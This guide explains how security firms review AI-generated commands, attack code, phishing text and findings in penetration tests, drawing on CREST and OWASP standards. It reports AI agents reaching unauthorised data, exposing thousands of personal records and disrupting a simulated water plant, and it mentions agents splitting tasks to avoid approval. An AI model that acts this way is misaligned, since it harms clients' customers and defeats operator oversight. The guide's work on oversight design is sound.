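# Human review of AI-generated work in penetration testing and red teaming

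## Where AI output enters a security test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems to find and report weaknesses. A red team exercise is an authorised simulated attack that also tests whether the client detects and responds to it. Companies and public bodies usually buy both from specialist firms, and testers now use AI in much of the work. They use language models for tasks such as summarising scan results and drafting reports. They also use agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running commands, and choose their next step from the results.

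Someone has to decide whether each of these outputs is fit to use. A wrong command can stop a system that customers depend on, and a wrong line in a report can persuade a client that a serious weakness does not exist. The operator, the tester who directs the AI tool, is the first person in a position to notice such errors, and for much of the output the only one. How much that matters depends on what the output is and where it goes next. This is easiest to see by following a single engagement, meaning one contracted test for one client, through to the retest that often comes after the final report.

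### One engagement, from scoping to retest

Suppose an insurer hires a firm to test its claims website and the internal servers behind it. They first agree on the scope, meaning the systems, accounts and people that the insurer authorises the firm to test. They also write rules of engagement, which set the permitted methods, hours, contacts and conditions for stopping. AI can already shape the test at this stage. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) covers a study of threat-led penetration testing, a type of red team exercise that imitates the attackers a particular organisation is likely to face. In these exercises, AI can influence how testers plan the engagement, rank intelligence and choose attack scenarios. Biases in a model or its training data can introduce generic patterns that make different attackers look alike. The insurer might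 then pay for a competent test that imitates the wrong attackers.

Reconnaissance comes next, when testers gather information about the target. Models can search large amounts of public material for exposed systems, employee information and supplier risks, according to *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments*, a blog post by the Canadian testing firm Packetlabs. They also help with enumeration, the listing of services, accounts and software on each machine. The output consists of lists, summaries and rankings. Reading public pages rarely does harm, but if a list includes an address that belongs to another company, the error can go unnoticed until a later step sends attack traffic there.

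In the exploitation stage, the tester runs AI output to try to exploit a suspected weakness. This output is often a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can exploit the weakness. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, describes its own testing pipeline, built from publicly available models, in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Separate agents handle different kinds of weakness. Each has access to the full target environment and adapts its approach to what it finds. CERT-EU reports that the pipeline consistently finds real, exploitable weaknesses in production-grade applications, but gives no error rate. It also warns that models can invent weaknesses and advises keeping a person involved in decisions to exploit or disclose them.

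AI-written attack code has improved quickly. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real critical vulnerabilities, the best agents at first succeeded 13% of the time. Less than a year later, according to CERT-EU, OpenAI reported 90% for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. That score is the developer's own, and client networks are messier than a benchmark. Still, an operator who approves a model's attack code today should expect it to affect the target.

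Once inside the claims website, the testers try to reach other machines, as an intruder would. This is called lateral movement, and the relevant AI output is the choice of which machine to try next and which account to use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran models against its own live systems and found that the most capable ones chained several flaws together, moved through the network and reached data they weren't authorised to access. At the insurer, a series of individually sensible steps could lead to the server that pays claims. That server is a production system, meaning it is in live use, so a testing error there can harm customers.

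Reporting turns the results into findings, each of which describes a weakness and includes evidence, a severity rating and advice on fixing it. Models draft the text and often supply the rating too. In AISI's tests, the models labelled issues "critical" or "high" without being asked to. AISI used a second model to filter some of those reports, and its engineers then checked the findings against the code and the live system. The advice can also be code. CERT-EU's pipeline writes a patch for each confirmed finding and can open a request to merge it into the application.

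After the insurer has made its repairs, the firm returns to check whether they worked. AI can help repeat the earlier checks and match new results to old ones, and its output at this stage is a judgment on whether each finding has been fixed. A finding wrongly marked "fixed" is a false negative, a real weakness that the test missed or declared absent. Some outputs remain in use after the engagement ends. CERT-EU's agents write their discoveries to a shared knowledge base for the other agents to build on, and a mistaken entry in such a knowledge base can mislead every agent that reads it.

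### Who checked the work before AI

Testing firms had review procedures long before they had language models. The clearest written account comes from CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms. Its guidance on the "Defensible Penetration Test" (CREST, 2023) divides a test into scoping, delivery and sign-off, and requires a suitably skilled person for each. The person who signs off must formally attest that the firm followed its accredited method and tested the agreed scope, and must record any constraints that prevented full coverage.

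In its qualification tables, CREST asks for level 4 on SFIA, a seven-level scale of professional responsibility, for scoping and delivery, and level 5 for sign-off. A company officer may also sign. One person can hold all three roles, so sign-off does not guarantee that a second person has reviewed the work.

The procedure also requires the report to contain enough information for the client to understand and reproduce each issue. The report must include a timeline of key activities, and the client can ask for the supporting logs, which should cover the accounts that testers modified, the programs they ran and their attempts to gain access. When CREST accredits a firm, it also examines the firm's oversight, quality control and points of escalation. In practice, quality control commonly includes a technical review, in which a colleague checks the draft report against the evidence before the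 firm sends it.

None of this required anyone to inspect each command before it ran. That was rarely necessary, because the tester who typed a command had usually chosen it, knew what it was for and could explain it afterwards. An operator working with AI may run code he did not write, against a target he did not pick, for reasons he has only skimmed. A signature at the end still attests to method and scope, but it is much weaker evidence than before that a competent person thought through the steps in between.

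### Gates, monitoring and audit

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements that fail in different ways. Suppose the AI tool proposes a command that would restart the insurer's claims database as a side effect.

A review gate is a point that an AI output cannot pass until a qualified person, the reviewer, accepts it. The operator can review routine outputs. For others, a firm may want elevated review, in which a qualified person other than the operator checks the output against stated evidence. In both cases, a command that could take down a database does not run if nobody responds.

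Under live monitoring, a command runs without prior approval while someone watches, and it continues unless that person steps in. This works for actions that unfold slowly or that the firm can undo, but badly for a restart that takes two seconds. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a scale of autonomy with the same boundary. At the "Supervised" level, a person approves each action before it takes effect, while at the "Conditional" level, the AI acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.

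The insurer will want an audit, but it comes later still, after customers have seen the error page. Someone reads the logs to work out why the database restarted, who had approved what, and whether the same thing could happen again.

There are fewer ways to review reports, because there is little to monitor once the client has the report. If a false finding passes the review before delivery, the audit will probably start with a complaint from the client.

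### What firms say they do

A survey CREST published in March 2026 covered 62 cybersecurity providers in 19 countries (Jones, 2026, *CREST Research*). Of these, 69% use AI in penetration testing, 76% increased their use over the past year, and 85% expect clients to ask about it. The share that increased their use is larger than the share that use AI in testing, so the two figures must come from different questions or different groups of firms.

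CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of organisations use AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning and enumeration. Only 9% use autonomous, agent-based testing, at most half a dozen firms in a sample of this size. Packetlabs' summary of the full report lists the tasks that still rely heavily on experienced people: exploitation, gaining higher privileges on a system, the work that follows a successful break-in, and lateral movement. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are more common than specialist testing platforms.

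Senior people from CREST member firms described a similar pattern at a roundtable CREST held in Abu Dhabi in February 2026. They used AI for reconnaissance, enumeration, configuration review, reporting and quality assurance, and some had cut preparation and reporting from weeks to days. They were more cautious about using it in core testing, production environments and high-assurance reporting. One participant described themselves as the "guard rail" for AI.

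The sources therefore differ on how risky it is to use AI for reporting. Packetlabs calls it relatively low risk from a technical perspective, which is fair for the insurer's servers, since a draft report cannot crash them. But the insurer pays for the report and acts on it, so the roundtable's caution about high-assurance reporting seems to merit more weight.

All of these figures are self-reported by providers. The respondents were CREST-accredited organisations, as Simpson (2026) noted in the press release of 31 March, so they had already chosen to submit to outside standards and may be more careful than the rest of the market. They also have a commercial reason to tell a trade body that people remain in charge. The survey is decent evidence of where firms find AI useful, but weaker evidence of how closely anyone reads the output.

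CREST's later study of threat-led testing, covered by Help Net Security, is smaller, with 26 providers, and leans towards financial services. Of these providers, 81% use AI beyond experimentation, and reporting and assessment is again the most common live use. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the questions about execution authority lets AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but one commercial provider does. These limits on autonomy may change, since 65% of respondents expect AI to support at least 40% of their threat-led testing tasks within a year.

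### Two sets of rules

CREST has since turned its position into requirements for firms. Its AI charter is based on nine principles proposed at the Abu Dhabi roundtable. One of them, as listed in Computer Weekly's *Cyber body Crest launches AI security charter*, is that competent staff oversee all AI-enabled activity and review its outputs. On 28 July 2026, CREST added two sets of AI requirements to its accreditation standards (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7 covers how a company governs its use of AI, and Annex B covers AI inside penetration tests. Both are optional, according to *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to pass.

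The other set of rules, which applies to platforms, is the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS), published in April 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Its 173 requirements cover autonomous testing platforms that vendors sell, providers run as a service or companies' own security teams build. It is still an early document, and in November 2026 its project page listed the launch version, 0.1.0, as the latest.

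OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS, 2026) has four levels of autonomy, from L1 Assisted to L4 Autonomous. Astra, a testing vendor that co-leads the project, lists the middle two as Supervised and Semi-Autonomous. The standard's requirement list does not label each autonomy requirement with a level, but the first 24 titles run from the most restricted mode to the least restricted and seem to fall into four groups of six. On that reading, the division of labour is as follows.

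| Level | What the platform does | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Assisted | Runs one technique at a time, with no chaining | The target, the technique, the settings and every next step |
| L2 Supervised | Links several steps within one phase and proposes actions | Whether to accept, change or refuse a proposed action |
| L3 Semi-Autonomous | Carries out a complete attack chain within set boundaries | The boundaries and the permitted kinds of action, in advance; the response to incidents |
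| L4 Autonomous | Manages a campaign across several targets without intervention and adapts its strategy | Whether to authorise this level, whether to allow irreversible actions, and when to stop |

The largest change comes between L2 and L3. OWASP requires approval gates at L1 and L2, where a person can review a particular action before it happens. At L3 the operator approves categories of action. In the insurer's case, he might allow the platform to test any login page within scope, and it might later test one he has never seen. His judgement then depends on how well he predicted what the category would include.

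L4 is harder to define. OWASP also requires human decision points before irreversible actions, and that requirement's title does not limit it to the lower levels, so "without intervention" presumably has exceptions. The L4 group recommends "dynamic scope adjustment", while a mandatory requirement elsewhere in the standard requires "immutable" enforcement of scope. The two are compatible if the platform may only choose among targets that the client has already authorised. Any wider reading would let the software expand the scope without the client's authorisation.

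By CREST's figures, most firms' work is at L1 or L2 or falls outside the scale, as when a chatbot drafts findings but executes no actions. The levels measure only who chooses and launches actions, so a firm that never goes beyond L1 can still send its client a report that a model wrote and nobody checked. APTS has separate requirements for validating what a platform reports.

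## Deciding which outputs need elevated review

A firm that runs every tool at L1 still has to decide which outputs need elevated review by a second person. These reviews take up experienced testers' time, and much AI output can do without them. A clumsy summary of the insurer's annual report harms nobody. Five questions can help a firm pick out the outputs that matter more:

1. Will the output touch a live system or a person?
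2. Can the firm undo its effect?
3. Would an error show quickly?
4. Will someone rely on the output without repeating the work?
5. Will anyone reuse it?

This scheme is an illustration, not a published standard. An output needs elevated review if it will touch a live system or a person and the firm cannot reliably undo its effect. It also needs elevated review if its errors would stay hidden while someone relied on it or reused it. For other outputs, the operator's own check is usually enough.

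### The harm behind each question

An output that stays on the operator's laptop can mislead the operator. Once it reaches a live system, it can also stop customers from making a claim, and a phishing email can frighten the employee who opens it. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project at Stanford, Ho gave four AI models thirty minutes each against two sandboxed targets, a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. An automated check tested every 20 seconds whether the target still worked. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten known weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks during that run. The other three models kept the plant running and found at most two weaknesses each. Ho ran each model once per target, which is too few to rank the models, but the results show that an agent can be good at finding weaknesses and still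 harm the system it is testing.

Some effects are easy to reverse. A tester can delete a test account that a tool added, provided someone recorded that it exists. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a guide to implementing the damage-prevention part of APTS, recommends that platforms record a system's state before and after each reversible change and test the rollback in advance. It also warns that deleting data is permanent and that rollback scripts can fail silently or only partly work.

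Disclosure is also permanent, so an operator who gives captured customer records to a model hosted by an outside company can't take them back. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned blog post about APTS, argues that a penetration test can itself become a data breach in this way. Its claim that the standard doesn't address the problem seems too strong, because OWASP lists data handling among the subjects of its supplier requirements.

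How quickly a firm notices an error depends on what it monitors. Automated health checks can reveal an outage quickly, and OWASP suggests running them every 30 seconds for critical systems and every minute for other production systems. But they can't detect that an agent has read too much. In half an hour on Ho's business website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of eleven known weaknesses, exposed personal records 21,619 times and opened pages containing credentials 33 times. The site passed every availability check, so an operator monitoring only for downtime would have missed the exposure. The counts include repeated views of the same records, so the number of people affected in a real case could be much lower.

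The fourth question is who would catch a mistake later. If a model wrongly suggests that a server is a promising target, the next test will probably find nothing and the firm will lose an hour. If the firm tells the insurer that its login function is sound, nobody is likely to repeat the work, because the insurer paid the firm to do it. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* adds that a language model's output varies between runs, so it might find a serious flaw one day and miss it the next. The post offers no measurements, but the variation is a good reason to treat a single run that finds no flaws as weak evidence.

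Reusing an output repeats any error in it. A script that deletes the wrong temporary files on one client's server will do the same at the next client, perhaps with a different operator who assumes a colleague has already checked it. Stored facts can also carry errors forward. The blog post describes a target that feeds false information to an agent, which then adds it to its record of the network.

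### Why severity alone is a poor guide

A finding's severity rating describes the harm an attacker could do with the weakness, not the harm a tester could do by demonstrating it. A firm that sends only findings rated "high" or "critical" to a second person, and leaves the rest to the operator, may therefore miss some demonstrations that could do harm.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rates its AI testing agent's findings in a typical way, using metrics from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way of scoring weaknesses. The metrics cover how remotely someone can carry out the attack, how difficult it is, what access it requires, whether it needs a user's help, and how it affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The severity of a weakness can differ from the risk of demonstrating it. A weakness that lets an attacker read every claim in the insurer's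 database would be critical, but a tester could demonstrate it safely with a single dummy record. One that lets a stranger lock customers out of their accounts might rate only "medium", even though a careless demonstration would lock out real customers.

Severity ratings can't help a firm decide whether to review a result of "no weakness found", because there is no finding to rate. And if a model wrongly rates a serious finding "low", a firm that uses severity to decide what to review will skip the review that could have corrected the rating.

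### What APTS classifies

APTS comes closer to what a firm needs because it classifies the tester's actions as well as the systems they affect. As Astra points out, it does not cover manual penetration tests or human-led red team exercises. A firm whose testers work with a chatbot would therefore be following its rules voluntarily.

The standard groups its requirements into three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, Tier 2 brings the total to 157, and Tier 3 includes every requirement. There is no certification body, and OWASP accepts a platform maker's assessment of its own product.

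Four requirements are directly relevant to deciding which outputs need elevated review. The implementation guide explains how to meet three of them, but it is advisory, and the text of the requirements takes precedence.

SC-001 requires impact classification. OWASP recommends four or five classes, from informational to critical, and advises platforms to classify every technique before using it, based on how far it could disrupt a system, expose data or slow down a service. Platforms also score the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. In one of the guide's examples, an attack on a payment database slowed queries for 15 minutes and scored 2 for confidentiality, 9 for integrity and 7 for availability. Integrity oddly gets the highest score, though the only harm described is a slowdown. Perhaps the score includes damage that the attack could have done. A firm that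 copies the method should decide whether to score possible or actual harm.

SC-002 adjusts those classes for the client's industry. Health data can fall under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and payment card data under PCI DSS, the card industry's security rules. The same database query might therefore be low impact when run on the insurer's list of branch offices but high impact when run on its medical claims. OWASP advises firms to involve legal or compliance staff when designing the classes, and warns against assuming that every system in scope is subject to the same legal requirements.

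SE-005 covers asset criticality, which is how much a system matters to the client. Astra lists the classes as Critical, Production, Non-Production and Unknown, and recommends using them to limit how much autonomy a platform gets. "Unknown" is useful because it stops an operator from treating an unidentified server as harmless. The other labels can mislead when a test system contains real data. Suppose the insurer copies a year of medical claims to a staging server, where developers try out changes. The server is non-production, but a leak from it would hurt the same people as a leak from a production server.

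Bugcrowd, a security testing company, handles this case better with a score out of 40, made up of as many as ten points each for business criticality, environment, data sensitivity and exposure. A staging server gets five points for its environment, half as many as a production server, but it gets the full ten for sensitivity if it holds regulated data. A firm should probably look at the four parts as well as the total, since a low score for one part can hide a high score for another in the total.

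SC-007, the fourth requirement, requires a platform to add up risk across an engagement. The OWASP (2026) requirement list places SC-001 and SE-005 in Tier 1, while SC-002 and SC-007 start at Tier 2. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim Tier 1 for a platform that classifies every action but neither adds up the risk across actions nor adjusts for medical records. A client with sensitive data should ask whether the platform does both.

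### When small actions add up

If a reviewer considers each action separately, every one can look acceptable even though nobody has approved their combined effect. Several hundred failed logins can lock customers out even though one does no harm, and Ho's website included that danger on purpose. Reading one customer record to prove a weakness is usually defensible, but reading thousands is hard to justify when one was enough.

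This is why OWASP recommends tying approval to cumulative impact. Under SC-007, a platform keeps a running score to which each action adds, and older actions gradually count for less. When the score crosses a threshold, the next action needs approval even if it is trivial by itself. The guide gives a common formula for the decay:

current risk = base risk × e^(−λt)

Base risk is the action's original score, t is the number of hours since the action, and λ sets how fast the score falls. OWASP recommends a λ of 0.1 for standard engagements, which leaves about 90% of the score after one hour and half after roughly seven. For sensitive environments it recommends 0.05, so the score takes twice as long to fall.

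Suppose that each login attempt scores 2, that the tool makes one attempt every two minutes, and that the firm requires approval for totals above 50. After 30 attempts, the formula gives a total of about 57, so the tool should already have stopped to ask for approval. But the same guide suggests halving the weight of anything more than five minutes old. With that setting, the total is 33 and the tool carries on. Both settings come from OWASP's examples, so a client can't tell much from a vendor's statement that its platform tracks cumulative risk. The client needs to know the scores, the threshold and the rate of decay.

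The reset rules matter at least as much. By default, OWASP recommends resetting the total to zero at the end of each test phase and after four hours without new risk, when the standard formula would still have kept about two thirds of it. An operator who stops at six in the evening and returns at nine the next morning therefore starts from zero. This makes sense for server load, which recovers overnight, but not for customer records the tool has copied or accounts it has left behind, which are still there in the morning. A firm could keep a second count, which never decays, of records viewed, accounts used and changes not yet reversed.

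Splitting the work among several agents makes the total easier to miss. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guidance on AI security, recommends cumulative limits across a whole chain of tool calls. It also lists "approval-splitting" as a possible sign of collusion between agents, which presumably means dividing a task so that no single part needs approval. Agents can also divide a task this way without colluding. For example, one agent lists servers, another picks a target and a third writes the attack code, and a mistake in the list can make an out-of-scope attack look in scope. The count should therefore cover the whole engagement, including the actions of every agent and operator.

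### Which review each output needs

The table below applies the five questions to ten common outputs. "Routine" means that the operator can be the reviewer.

| Output | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research summary | Routine; elevated if it goes into the report or decides whom to target | Later work usually exposes errors, but a wrong name can involve an outsider |
| Scan command | Routine within agreed limits; elevated for critical, fragile or unidentified systems | The load normally ends with the scan, but some equipment may not recover by itself |
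| Attack code | Routine on an isolated test system; elevated on a live one | Side effects are hard to predict and may outlast the test |
| Destructive or persistent change | Elevated, with the client's agreement | The firm may be unable to restore the earlier state |
| Use of captured credentials | Elevated | The tester acts as a real person and may see data that the test doesn't require |
| Phishing text | Elevated | Nobody can take back its effect on the person who reads it |
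| Severity rating | Elevated before delivery | The client decides what to repair first on the strength of it |
| "No weakness found" | Elevated before delivery | The client may stop looking |
| Repair advice | Elevated before delivery | The client may apply it to a live system after the testers have left |
| Reusable script | Elevated before the firm shares it, and again after changes | One error can affect many clients |

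These are starting points, and the rules of engagement may be stricter. Scan limits, for example, are worth agreeing in advance. For low-impact actions, OWASP suggests starting with at most 100 requests per second to each machine, or 10 for critical machines. It also warns that testers can exceed limits during reconnaissance without noticing. This can easily happen when a model picks the settings.

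Three of the rows concern the final report. Firms where a colleague already checks each draft against the evidence may need little extra work for these, as long as the colleague receives the evidence as well as the model's text. Attack code, credentials and phishing text are more likely to need a new review step, since operators have often handled these themselves.

### Four outputs from the insurer's test

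Suppose that in one day of the insurer's test, the AI tool produces a summary of public documents, a scan command for a test host, attack code for the live server that pays claims, and a conclusion that the login function has no vulnerabilities.

| Question | Public-document summary | Scan of a test host | Attack code for the payment server | "Clear" verdict on login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches a live system or person? | No | No, if the host is isolated | Yes | No |
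| Can the firm undo it? | Yes, by correcting it | Yes, by rebuilding the host | Not reliably | Only until the insurer acts on it |
| Would an error show quickly? | Usually, once testers use it | Yes | An outage would; an altered payment might not | No |
| Will someone rely on it without repeating the work? | Rarely | No | Possibly, as proof of a finding | Yes, the insurer |
| Will anyone reuse it? | Within this test | Unlikely | Perhaps at the retest | Perhaps as a baseline next year |
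| Review | Routine | Routine | Elevated | Elevated |

The scan is routine only if the test host is separate from production. Test systems sometimes share a database or a network gateway with production, so a heavy scan of one can slow down the other. OWASP recommends mapping such connections before testing starts, with help from people who know the client's systems. If the insurer's staff can't say what the host connects to, the operator should ask for elevated review.

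The attack code is the obvious case for elevated review. Even if it works as intended, it could leave a payment half finished or send one twice, and the firm can't recall money that has reached a bank account. The section "Reviewing commands and attack code before they reach client systems" covers what the second person should look for in such code.

The login verdict is easier to overlook because it can't break anything and might be a single sentence in an eighty-page report. But if the model tested only one type of account, or its session expired halfway through, the insurer could leave a serious weakness open for a year while believing that the login had been checked. The verdict meets the second condition for elevated review because the error would stay hidden while the insurer relied on it. "Reviewing findings and reports before the client relies on them" covers the evidence that such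 a verdict needs.

### Should everything get elevated review?

Seven of the ten output types in the table always need elevated review, so a firm might reasonably question whether sorting is worthwhile. If the operator mislabels a dangerous command as routine, the second person never sees it. Sending every output to a second person removes that risk and is easier to explain to a client.

That may well be the right rule for a short test of a hospital's patient monitors. But in most engagements the three remaining types probably make up the bulk of the output, because one finding can follow dozens of scans, summaries and trial runs. A second person who has to approve all of them will have less time for the payment-server code and may start approving out of habit. "What an operator's judgement can and cannot catch" discusses how much a heavy workload weakens judgement.

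NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the security of AI and other non-human identities, makes a similar argument about agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. It argues that requiring approval for every action creates false confidence and encourages people to bypass the controls. It would leave low-risk, read-only tasks automated if the request is narrow and continually validated. NHIMG gives no data to support this opinion, and "read-only" is a weaker safeguard in security testing than it sounds, since the agent on Ho's website did much of its harm by reading. But the basic point is sound. The firm can reduce the danger of wrong labels more easily by having someone other than the operator set the default class for each type of output, and by letting the operator raise a class but not lower it.

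### Are the classes only guesses?

Another objection is that nobody knows the risk until the test is under way. Clients commission tests partly because they don't fully understand their own systems. If the insurer has forgotten that an old server still handles payments, the class the firm assigns to that server on Monday morning will be wrong.

Ho's results give this objection some support. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini exposed thousands of records on the website but caused no outage and no unsafe change at the water plant. Claude Haiku was disruptive on both, but far more so at the plant. In Ho's analysis, about 22% of the variation in safety scores came from the pairing of model and target, and 75% from the model itself. The 22% also includes chance, because each pairing was run only once. Even so, a tool's good behaviour at the last client seems limited evidence of how it will behave at the next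 one.

A firm can improve these guesses, however. OWASP recommends documenting at least ten realistic cases with their measured effects, including some that turned out worse than expected. By comparing those effects with the classes it had assigned, the firm will learn where it tends to be too optimistic. The operator can also treat each class as provisional during an engagement. If a supposedly minor server turns out to hold medical claims, the operator moves the pending actions against it up a class before any of them run.

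The firm will still get some answers wrong, mostly on the first two questions, which depend on how an unfamiliar system reacts. The last two depend much less on the target. The firm knows before the test starts that the insurer will rely on the report and that other testers will reuse the scripts in its shared library, so it has little excuse for getting those wrong.

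## Reviewing commands and attack code before they reach client systems

One of the four outputs in the insurer's test, the attack code for the payment server, can do damage within seconds of approval. The second person has to check it before it runs, and needs to see more than the code. The table below lists six review steps in order. No standard prescribes this exact sequence, though the CREST and OWASP requirements cover parts of it. The quickest check comes first, because a wrong address takes five minutes to find and makes the other steps unnecessary.

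| Step | What the reviewer must see | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the target | The entry in the signed scope, and a lookup from the same day showing who controls the system | Mistyped or invented addresses; systems that have changed hands |
| 2. State the effects | The intended effect and the worst plausible one, in the operator's own words | A demonstration that does more than the finding needs |
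| 3. Read the code | All of it, including anything it downloads | Extra connections, bulk copying, deletions, endless retries |
| 4. Try it out | A log from a matching, isolated test system, with its state before and after | Crashes and side effects that the reader missed |
| 5. Confirm how to stop and undo it | A successful stop and a successful restoration on the test system | Code that outlives the operator's session; incomplete clean-up |
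| 6. Release it | A record naming the file, target, operator and time window | Later edits; use on another server or at a bad hour |

### The target and the intended effect

An address that belonged to the insurer in March may belong to someone else in May, because cloud providers reassign released addresses to other customers and companies let domain names lapse. The reviewer therefore needs a fresh lookup as well as the contract.

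The OWASP requirement list includes two other traps: wildcard domains and private addresses. A scope that uses a wildcard to cover every site under the insurer's domain may include a careers page that a recruitment company runs. Networks reuse the same private address ranges, so the payment server's address on the insurer's network might lead to a printer in the operator's office.

The insurer may also lack the right to authorise a test of a machine it uses, because a hosting company owns it. When planning a test, the British firm Pen Test Partners (PTP, 2024) asks whether all parties have authorised it. For a hosted server, the reviewer should see the host's consent or a published policy that allows such tests. Accounts need permission too, so the testers should not use a password that opens the payment server if it belongs to a supplier's employee who was never asked.

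For the second step, before anyone opens the code, the operator writes one sentence describing its intended effect and another describing its worst plausible effect. The first might be "shows that a stranger can read one dummy payment record", and the second might be "sends a real payment twice". If the operator can't write the first sentence, he probably doesn't know what the model has produced. If the worst plausible effect is much worse than the finding justifies, he can ask for a gentler demonstration, such as one that reads a record instead of changing it.

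Some tools produce a version of this statement automatically. *Safe-harbor design*, the documentation of a small open-source testing tool, describes a "dry-run" mode in which each technique reports in plain English what it would have done, without touching the network. This works when a programmer has written and described the techniques in advance. When a model writes both the code and the description, the same misunderstanding can make both wrong, so the operator should still write their own statement.

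### Reading the code and trying it out

The reviewer then reads the code and looks for anything those two sentences don't cover. He lists every address it contacts, everything it changes or deletes, and any data it sends elsewhere. He also checks what happens when a step fails, because a script that retries without limit can overload a slow server. Comments in AI-written code are unreliable, since they may describe what the operator asked for when the code does something else. If neither the operator nor the reviewer can explain a line, the operator should take it out and see whether the demonstration still works.

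Reviewers miss problems when they only read code, particularly in long scripts, so the fourth step is a trial on a test system. The system has to match the target's software version and settings, or a clean run proves little. Even a good copy rarely has the insurer's traffic or its connections to banks, so a trial can show that the code leaves a stray account behind but is much less likely to show that it slows down payments on the last working day of the month.

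The test system also has to be isolated, and the reviewer should ask for proof. The simplest proof is a log showing a failed attempt to connect from that system to an outside address.

In the fifth step, the operator stops the code halfway through the same trial, checks that nothing is still running on the target, and restores the earlier state. On the live server, he'll also need someone at the insurer who can restart the service and answers the phone at that hour. The section "Who may approve, how fast, and when to escalate" covers who may order a stop and when.

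Finally, the reviewer releases one file for one target and one period. The record should include the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits even one character. It should also state the time zone, which has its own APTS requirement, because 2 a.m. in London is 9 p.m. in Toronto, when customers may still be filing claims.

Routine commands don't need all six steps. For a script the firm uses often, a reviewer can read the code once and repeat only the first, second and last steps for each new target. If the next server runs different software, the reviewer adds another trial.

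An agent that writes its own code during the test is harder to review, because the code doesn't exist yet when the review takes place. If the platform pauses before each action, the reviewer can check the code then. Otherwise, the reviewer can check only the agent's instructions, the tools it may use and the systems it can reach over the network.

### Messages to the client's staff

The steps need adapting for simulated phishing emails, which affect people rather than servers. The target is a list of named people, and a model that compiles it from public pages can include former employees, contractors and strangers who share a name with someone at the insurer. The reviewer should compare every address with a list from the client. *Safe-harbor design* similarly allows credential-based techniques only against accounts that someone has listed individually.

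The worst plausible effect of a phishing message depends on what the recipient will believe. A model asked for the most convincing message may well produce a fake redundancy notice or medical result, because people open those. The operator has little reason to object, since the operator's report will include the click rate. The reviewer should therefore agree with the client beforehand which subjects are off limits, and refuse any message that impersonates a real organisation, such as a bank or police force, without its consent.

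When he reads the text, he checks where the links lead and what data the linked page stores. The page only has to record that someone typed a password, so it doesn't need to store the password itself. He also looks for personal details that the model found during reconnaissance. Mentioning the school that an employee's children attend would probably raise the click rate, but no client should want to defend doing so.

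If an AI tool writes 300 personalised phishing emails, a reviewer who checks only one learns little about the other 299. Older phishing tests mostly didn't have this problem. The reviewer can read every email, or the firm can limit the tool to a fixed text with blanks for names and job titles. An agent that answers an employee's reply is sending a new message that nobody has reviewed, so the exchange should end at the employee's first reply unless a person approves each answer.

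Sending the phishing emails to the firm's own inboxes first will catch broken links and wrong names. Once the real emails are out, the firm can only take down the page they link to and tell staff about the test. Someone at the client, ideally on the help desk, should know the date in advance in case an employee forwards the message to relatives or calls the police.

### What CREST asks of accredited firms

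Two requirements in CREST's Annex B apply directly to this stage. CREST says the annex is meant to provide assurance that firms use AI in penetration tests in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". The most detailed public account of the individual requirements is a paraphrase by Kucinic, Packetlabs' vice-president of operations, in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* Packetlabs was among the first ten firms to gain the accreditation, so he has had to work with the original. Applicants should still use CREST's own wording, since a paraphrase can blur the difference between a duty and a recommendation.

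PT-AI.2 covers scope, authorisation and rules of engagement. Kucinic writes that AI-assisted activity must stay within the approved scope, and that AI should never cause unauthorised testing or widen the scope without the client's approval. A tool may therefore suggest testing a newly discovered server, but the operator has to get the insurer's approval before anyone tests it. The records from the first and last steps of the review would be reasonable evidence that a firm complies.

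PT-AI.4 covers AI-generated offensive content, including attack code. Firms must prevent "unsafe or uncontrolled" outputs from being used against production systems. "Unsafe" seems to describe code that could do harm even after review, such as by sending a payment twice, and "uncontrolled" seems to describe code that nobody has read, even if it is harmless. The middle steps of the review deal with both problems.

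Kucinic's summary of PT-AI.4 mentions only production systems. Read literally, it would leave out a staging server that holds a year of real medical claims, and probably also phishing text, which targets employees rather than systems. Firms would do well to apply the rule to both anyway.

The annex also excludes fully autonomous offensive AI. Packetlabs promises that AI-assisted testing happens only under the direct supervision of qualified testers, and that a person validates each AI output before it influences a finding. Validating outputs protects the report but does less to protect the payment server, because a command can do damage long before it influences any finding. Whether supervision protects the server depends on whether "direct supervision" means that testers approve a command before it runs or only watch it run.

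Poireault treats all the July additions as optional, but Kucinic says only Annex B is optional and Domain 7 is part of the baseline. CREST lists Domain 7 within its Company General Requirements, which fits Kucinic's account better. PT-AI.2 and PT-AI.4 are optional in both accounts, so a client can't assume that a CREST-accredited firm has met them.

### Scope checks in software

PT-AI.2, at least in paraphrase, sets a limit but doesn't specify how to enforce it. APTS is more specific, with two requirements that are mandatory from Tier 1. SE-006 requires a platform to validate scope before each action, and SE-009 requires "hard deny lists" of systems the platform must never touch. If the insurer authorises a whole block of addresses and one belongs to the building's fire alarm system, the scope check would allow an attack on the alarms, but a deny list that names the system would block it.

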